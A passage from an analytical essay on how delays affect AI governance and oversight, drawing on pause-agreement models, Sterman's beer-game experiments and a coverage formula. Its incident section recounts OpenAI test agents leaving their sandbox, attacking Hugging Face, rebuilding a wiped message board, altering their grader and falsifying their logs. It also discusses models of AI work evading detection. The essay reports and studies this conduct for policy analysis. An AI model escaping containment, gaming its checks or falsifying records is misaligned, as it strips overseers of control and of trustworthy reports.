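Delays can also undermine an agreement between governments that both understand the situation correctly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. If the leader halts and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than the six-month lag because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

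The leader must detect the breach and restart its own programme before the follower catches up, so the detection delay plus the implementation delay must be shorter than the catch-up time. But both countries keep installing hardware during the pause, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and runs faster.

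| Start of the secret programme | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months |
| One year into the pause | 8.6 months |
| Two years into the pause | 5.7 months |

Inspectors who reliably found a breach within ten months would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later. They would have no visible warning of this, because the gap in capability stays the same throughout. Negotiators who judged their safety by that gap would be making an error close to stock-flow failure, since the pause stops one stock, capability, from growing while another, installed computing power, keeps accumulating.

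Gan also asks how long both countries would be willing to pay for the monitoring. The less time they have to respond, the more intensively they must monitor to make cheating unattractive, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In his main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If restarting takes one month, the limit falls to 14.8 months, and if it takes two, to 10.9, so each month of implementation delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, calls for a five-year pause.

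Gan acknowledges that these dates depend heavily on numbers he chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If computing power doubles every three months, the limit is again 10.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. Matched safety research would extend the agreement in the main example to 25.5 months.

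The model's definition of losing is also a weakness. In the model, the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes the paused frontier. Yet in Gan's own calibration, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. A quick response to a secret breach is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, which is a plausible assumption. The claim that catch-up time shrinks is more secure, because it requires only that computing power keeps growing while the paused capabilities stay fixed.

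### The case for acting early and adapting

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give the fullest argument for what regulators should do about delay, though their paper, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, uses no equations. They note that new abilities can appear in AI models without warning, and that one faulty model can cause failures in many connected systems at once. By the time regulators understand such a problem, it may be too late to contain it.

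They recommend acting early, on incomplete information, as in a pandemic, when closing borders does the most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is. They argue that the losses from waiting multiply as harm spreads, while the losses from acting early often only add up. A regulator might therefore tighten a safety standard when interim tests suggest a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. They also want regulation that can work at scale. If thousands of firms use the same faulty trading software, manual inspection won't keep up, and automated oversight may be necessary despite its own risks.

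The argument about costs is sound when harm spreads exponentially, and Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to such cases. But the benefits of a technology can compound too, and when they do, an early restriction gives up more of them the longer it lasts. The comparison then depends on whether the harm or the benefits grow faster and on how easily regulators can lift the restriction.

Kolt and colleagues' other main recommendation is adaptive regulation, which changes as new information comes in. They find that existing frameworks partly allow for this. For example, the United States calls its voluntary risk-management framework a "living document", and the EU can amend parts of its AI Act without passing a new law. None of the frameworks they examine specifies what information should trigger a change. They think this may be an advantage, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency.

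Sterman's results are a reason for more caution on this point. Beer-game players adapted every week, and most still did badly because they kept ordering to fix shortages that their earlier orders already covered. A regulator who revises the rules after each new incident could overcorrect in the same way if last year's rules have not yet taken effect. Kolt and colleagues do not discuss how regulators should allow for measures already under way. Regulators can both act early and adapt often, but they then need a record of what they have already started and when to expect results.

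### Beliefs turned into numbers

An old objection to system dynamics is that it puts precise numbers on things nobody understands well, and so makes guesses look like knowledge. The pause model is easy to criticize on these grounds because it measures AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully general human-level ability, and represents sudden scandals as a smooth "incident rate". WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge that the model encodes their beliefs about what causes what, and that they reconsidered its logic whenever it produced an implausible outcome.

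They reply that building the model made them less certain. They grew uncomfortable with assumptions they had never examined once they had to state them precisely enough to calculate with, and they became aware of more things they didn't know. They consider the causal diagram the main product and the simulation only a check that the diagram is consistent.

This is a good reason to build such a model, but a weaker reason to show its graphs to other people. The intended users, activists and policymakers, can adjust the settings and watch the curves change without having worked through the doubts. Because the team revised the model until its results looked plausible, their plausibility is not evidence that the model is right. The usual safeguard is a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs across reasonable ranges to see whether the conclusions hold. WillPetillo and colleagues call this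 the natural next step and say they lacked the time and tools for it. The small capacity-limiter model doesn't need one in the same way, since its result follows from the equations whatever the numbers. But a single delay changed that result, so the choice of equations needs testing as much as the inputs do.

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the research group EleutherAI, shows how changing a model's inputs can change its conclusion. The paper models whether human oversight keeps pace as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Some of that work is "uncooperative", meaning that it tends to produce systems that are harder to oversee. With the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. But it falls just below 10% if cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems at half the estimated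 rate, or if detection and repair work three to six times better than assumed.

EleutherAI's range of uncertainty therefore includes both success and failure, and the model cannot forecast which will happen. In the model, the rate of accidental production affects the outcome more than how easily AI systems evade detection, so that rate is most worth measuring. For the pause model, the quantities most worth measuring are how strongly and how late governments respond to a widening gap.

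## What the experiments imply for human oversight of AI

Sterman's subjects managed simulated factories and beer inventories, so any lesson for the people who oversee AI is an inference. Drawing that inference requires deciding what would count as the stock and the supply line in AI oversight.

The stock is the capacity to test and supervise AI systems, including trained inspectors, evaluation teams and working monitoring software. It shrinks when inspectors leave and when old tests become inadequate for new models. The desired stock is the capacity needed to oversee the AI systems in use and under test. The supply line is everything overseers have started that doesn't yet add to the stock: inspectors in training, commissioned audits, and laws passed but not yet in force. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December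 2027, or August 2028 for some of them, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026).

The models that AI companies have trained but not released are also a supply line. They add to the work awaiting overseers, so an overseer who forgets them will do too little.

Companies create feedback when they adapt to rules, as in Paz's invented example of the hiring software. Oversight can also create some of its own workload, much as the investors' orders created some of their own demand. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's servers. Its rival Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). The search only revealed incidents that had already happened. If a regulator mistook the higher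 count for worsening behaviour and ordered more monitoring, the count would probably rise again.

### Two errors that partly cancel out

Suppose an agency has 60 inspectors, needs 100, and takes a year to train each new one. Every quarter it hires half the number it is short of. If it forgets the trainees, it hires 20 each quarter and has taken on 80 before the first can start work, twice as many as it needed. If it counts the trainees, it hires 20, then 10, then 5, then 2 or 3, about 38 in all. Overseers who forget the supply line, meaning the measures already under way but not yet in effect, therefore adopt too many.

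This assumes that the agency will still need 100 inspectors when the new ones are ready. If the workload doubles every year, it will need 200 a year from now, and an agency that aims at today's need will have too few, however carefully it counts. When the workload doubles every T months and new capacity takes τ months to arrive, capacity sized to today's need will cover this share of the need on arrival:

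coverage = 2^(−τ/T)

| Delay (τ) | Need doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 12 months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 24 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |

Even if the agency updates its target every month, coverage stays at 50% when the delay and the doubling time are both 12 months, because the inspectors who start work each month match the need of a year earlier. To keep up, the agency would have to aim at twice today's need.

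These doubling times are only illustrations. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that neither AI capability nor the capacity to control it has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may have some margin. The formula also applies only to capacity that comes in fixed amounts, such as staff. A law that requires a test of every new model applies to any number of models, but people still have to run the tests.

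One error leads to hiring too many inspectors and the other to hiring too few, so correcting only one can make things worse. Suppose the agency keeps aiming at 100 inspectors while the workload doubles every year. After 21 months, when the last of the first year's recruits finish training, the work requires 336. The agency has 140 inspectors if it ignored its trainees when hiring, but only 98 if it counted them. The advice to keep track of measures already under way is therefore safe only when combined with a forecast of the workload.

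In Sterman's 1989 experiments, outside demand rose once and then stayed level, so they are direct evidence only that people forget orders they have placed but not yet received. Paich and Sterman's simulated market did grow rapidly, but their students sometimes built too much and sometimes too little, so those results don't show a general tendency to build too little.

### How long the responses to one incident took

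The break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July gives real examples of delay. The company was testing experimental models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents running on these models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarises the company's own report more harshly, writing that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service through which the agents communicated and wiped their message board. The agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

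The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face days later, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also reports that staff did not know about the attack for several days.

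OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and California sued the company on 16 November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Between those dates, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A scientific panel set up by the United Nations General Assembly published a brief on the incident in September.

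| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First signs (May) | OpenAI understands their significance (July) | About 2 months |
| OpenAI's announcement (21 July) | OpenAI's and METR's reports (26 August) | 36 days |
| OpenAI's announcement (21 July) | UN panel's brief (21 September) | 62 days |
| OpenAI's announcement (21 July) | California's lawsuit (16 November) | 118 days |

It is less obvious when the response was complete. Liu, who writes about robots' effect on work, separates three delays. Observational lag lasts until an effect becomes reliably visible, institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag lasts until support reaches the people affected. Liu reports no measurements of these lags, but the definitions are strict enough to be useful elsewhere. For example, changing an enforceable duty or opening a formal review counts as a substantive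 response, but making a public statement doesn't.

By that standard, the two months from May to July were observational lag, and the August reports did not end the institutional lag. California's lawsuit asks a court to make OpenAI change its practices, but filing it did not change the company's duties. On the strictest reading, the institutional lag had not ended after 118 days. A looser reading would end it at the Attorney General's earlier subpoena of OpenAI, which could count as opening a formal review.

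AI oversight has no single critical delay, because a response that is quick enough to keep up with an industry's growth can be too slow to stop a break-in. If the need for oversight doubles every year, capacity that arrives after 118 days still covers 80% of it. Capacity that arrives after three and a half years, the time between the AI Act's adoption and its main high-risk duties, covers only 9%. But the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it, so only a safeguard already in place could have stopped it.

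These dates also don't show that anyone misperceived feedback in Sterman's sense. Engineers who see odd traffic but miss its importance have failed to detect a problem, which is different from forgetting a remedy they have already started.

### What each remedy corrects

A public register of measures under way, with the date each should take effect, would help officials remember them. Sterman's investors could see the supply line and still failed to account for it fully, so the register would do more good if officials had to subtract the measures listed from what they think is needed before proposing new ones. Publishing companies' pipelines of unreleased models would help with the opposite error, doing too little, by showing overseers some of the work that is coming.

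Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, for each new generation of models, a company publish how long the models took to build and how long an independent team took to check them, using a review defined in advance. They use the term "review debt" for the unresolved findings that a company carries into its next generation.

That debt is a stock, so the two durations alone don't determine whether it grows. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and a review takes six. One team can review two models a year while the company builds three, so one model a year goes unreviewed. Two teams could review four, so no backlog would build up even though each review still took longer than building a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore treat the comparison of durations as a warning and rely more on a rule, published in advance, about what a company must finish before its next major step.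 Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, and they acknowledge that the theory behind the proposal doesn't show it will work.

Such a rule corrects the error of aiming at today's need by holding the need down until capacity catches up. It is usually applied just before release, which would have been too late in July because the models were still being tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give an independent supervisor the power to stop large training runs and keep agents inside a sandbox. However, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox without permission. To prevent that, the check would have to come before the test and establish that the sandbox can hold the model.

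Triggers agreed in advance shorten the time between noticing a problem and acting on it. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where a review starts if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. The numbers are illustrative, but a trigger based on growth is useful because it can start a review before the level is alarming. But a trigger could automate the beer players' mistake unless its formula subtracts the remedies already on their way. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that people still have to define, measure and verify the trigger, so it doesn't remove their discretion.

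Faster reporting reduces both errors, since less builds up in the supply line and the need grows less during the delay. If the need doubles every year, cutting the whole delay from 12 months to six raises coverage from 50% to 71%. But reporting is only part of the delay, and taking two months off the AI Act's three and a half years would raise coverage from 9% to 10%.

The reports also have to be true. The agents in the OpenAI incident altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want the monitoring system, never the agent, to write the record. Automated monitors could react much faster than people, but the beer-game results are a reason to test AI agents before leaving larger decisions to them.

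Slower development raises coverage by lengthening the doubling time. Going from 12 months to 24 raises coverage as much as halving the delay. It does not help a regulator who forgets what they have started, and it would leave that regulator with more surplus capacity, because there would be less growth to use it up. It is also hard to arrange. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its progress, and the heads of several rivals broadly agreed. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, a company can slow only itself, and one that paused alone could lose its place without making the world safer.

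### Students and institutions

The experiments used students playing a game, so the results may not apply to institutions. Governments have archives, lawyers and published timetables, and they seem unlikely to forget a law whose starting dates are in the text. Sterman had the same doubt about whether the results applied to real firms.

Sterman's answer for firms, that each knows only its own part of the supply line, is also the best reply here. Rosenbacke and colleagues list five proposals on AI from September 2026 alone: Amodei's call to slow down, a draft code of conduct from Microsoft, plans to put outside evaluators inside companies, the UN panel's list of options and a strategy for Europe. Each organisation presumably knows its own plans, but none is responsible for the total. These measures do different jobs, though, and five may still be too few. A study of what these organisations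 know about one another's plans would test the idea.

This objection is weaker against the coverage formula because the formula assumes nothing about psychology. An expert body that builds for today's need will fall behind as surely as a student would.

### Competition as another explanation

People may also act late because they are in a race, even if they understand the delays. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose "Safe", which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a one-in-five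 chance of ending after each further round.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

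The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in the full model only when the analysis included first-round choices, and it applied when both players had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The race also had no supply line for players to overlook, so it cannot show whether competition matters more than misperception. It does suggest that a rival's behaviour can lead people to take risks they know about.

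Sterman's investors, however, did badly even with no rival and no time limit. In a laboratory, either cause can be enough to produce poor results.

For AI companies, competition is probably a better explanation than misperception. Their leaders have said publicly that progress is too fast, so they have almost certainly noticed the problem. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth before safety. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, which is at least consistent with a pressure they all share. Misperception is more plausible for regulators and auditors, because hiring early would not put them behind a competitor.

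This distinction affects which remedy will work. Better records will not slow a company that knows what it is doing and fears its rivals. An agreement among the rivals might slow it, but whoever designs the agreement still has to allow for delays, as Gan's model of a pause shows.

### Slow adoption

There may be more time to build oversight capacity than the fast doubling times suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them wrote earlier for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. If they are right, much of the need for oversight grows with the use of AI, and more slowly than its capabilities. If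 that need doubled only every three years, capacity that took a year to arrive would cover 79% of it, and capacity that took two years would cover 63%.

This is a good argument about harms that come through adoption, such as bad decisions in hospitals or lost jobs, but it is much weaker for harms that arise during development. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI, so the attack did not depend on anyone adopting them. Adoption may also speed up. Liu expects robots to spread gradually at first because they need capital, safety certification and changes to the workplace, but thinks software updates could then spread improvements faster than institutions adjust. He presents this as a possibility and has little deployment data to test it.

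Some of the extra time also comes from oversight itself. Kapoor and colleagues list regulation among the things that hold back AI's impact. They want to speed up some regulatory processes, such as the testing of new drugs, but they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. If governments speed up approvals before they have the staff to supervise what they approve, they will lose the time that slow adoption was supposed to give them.
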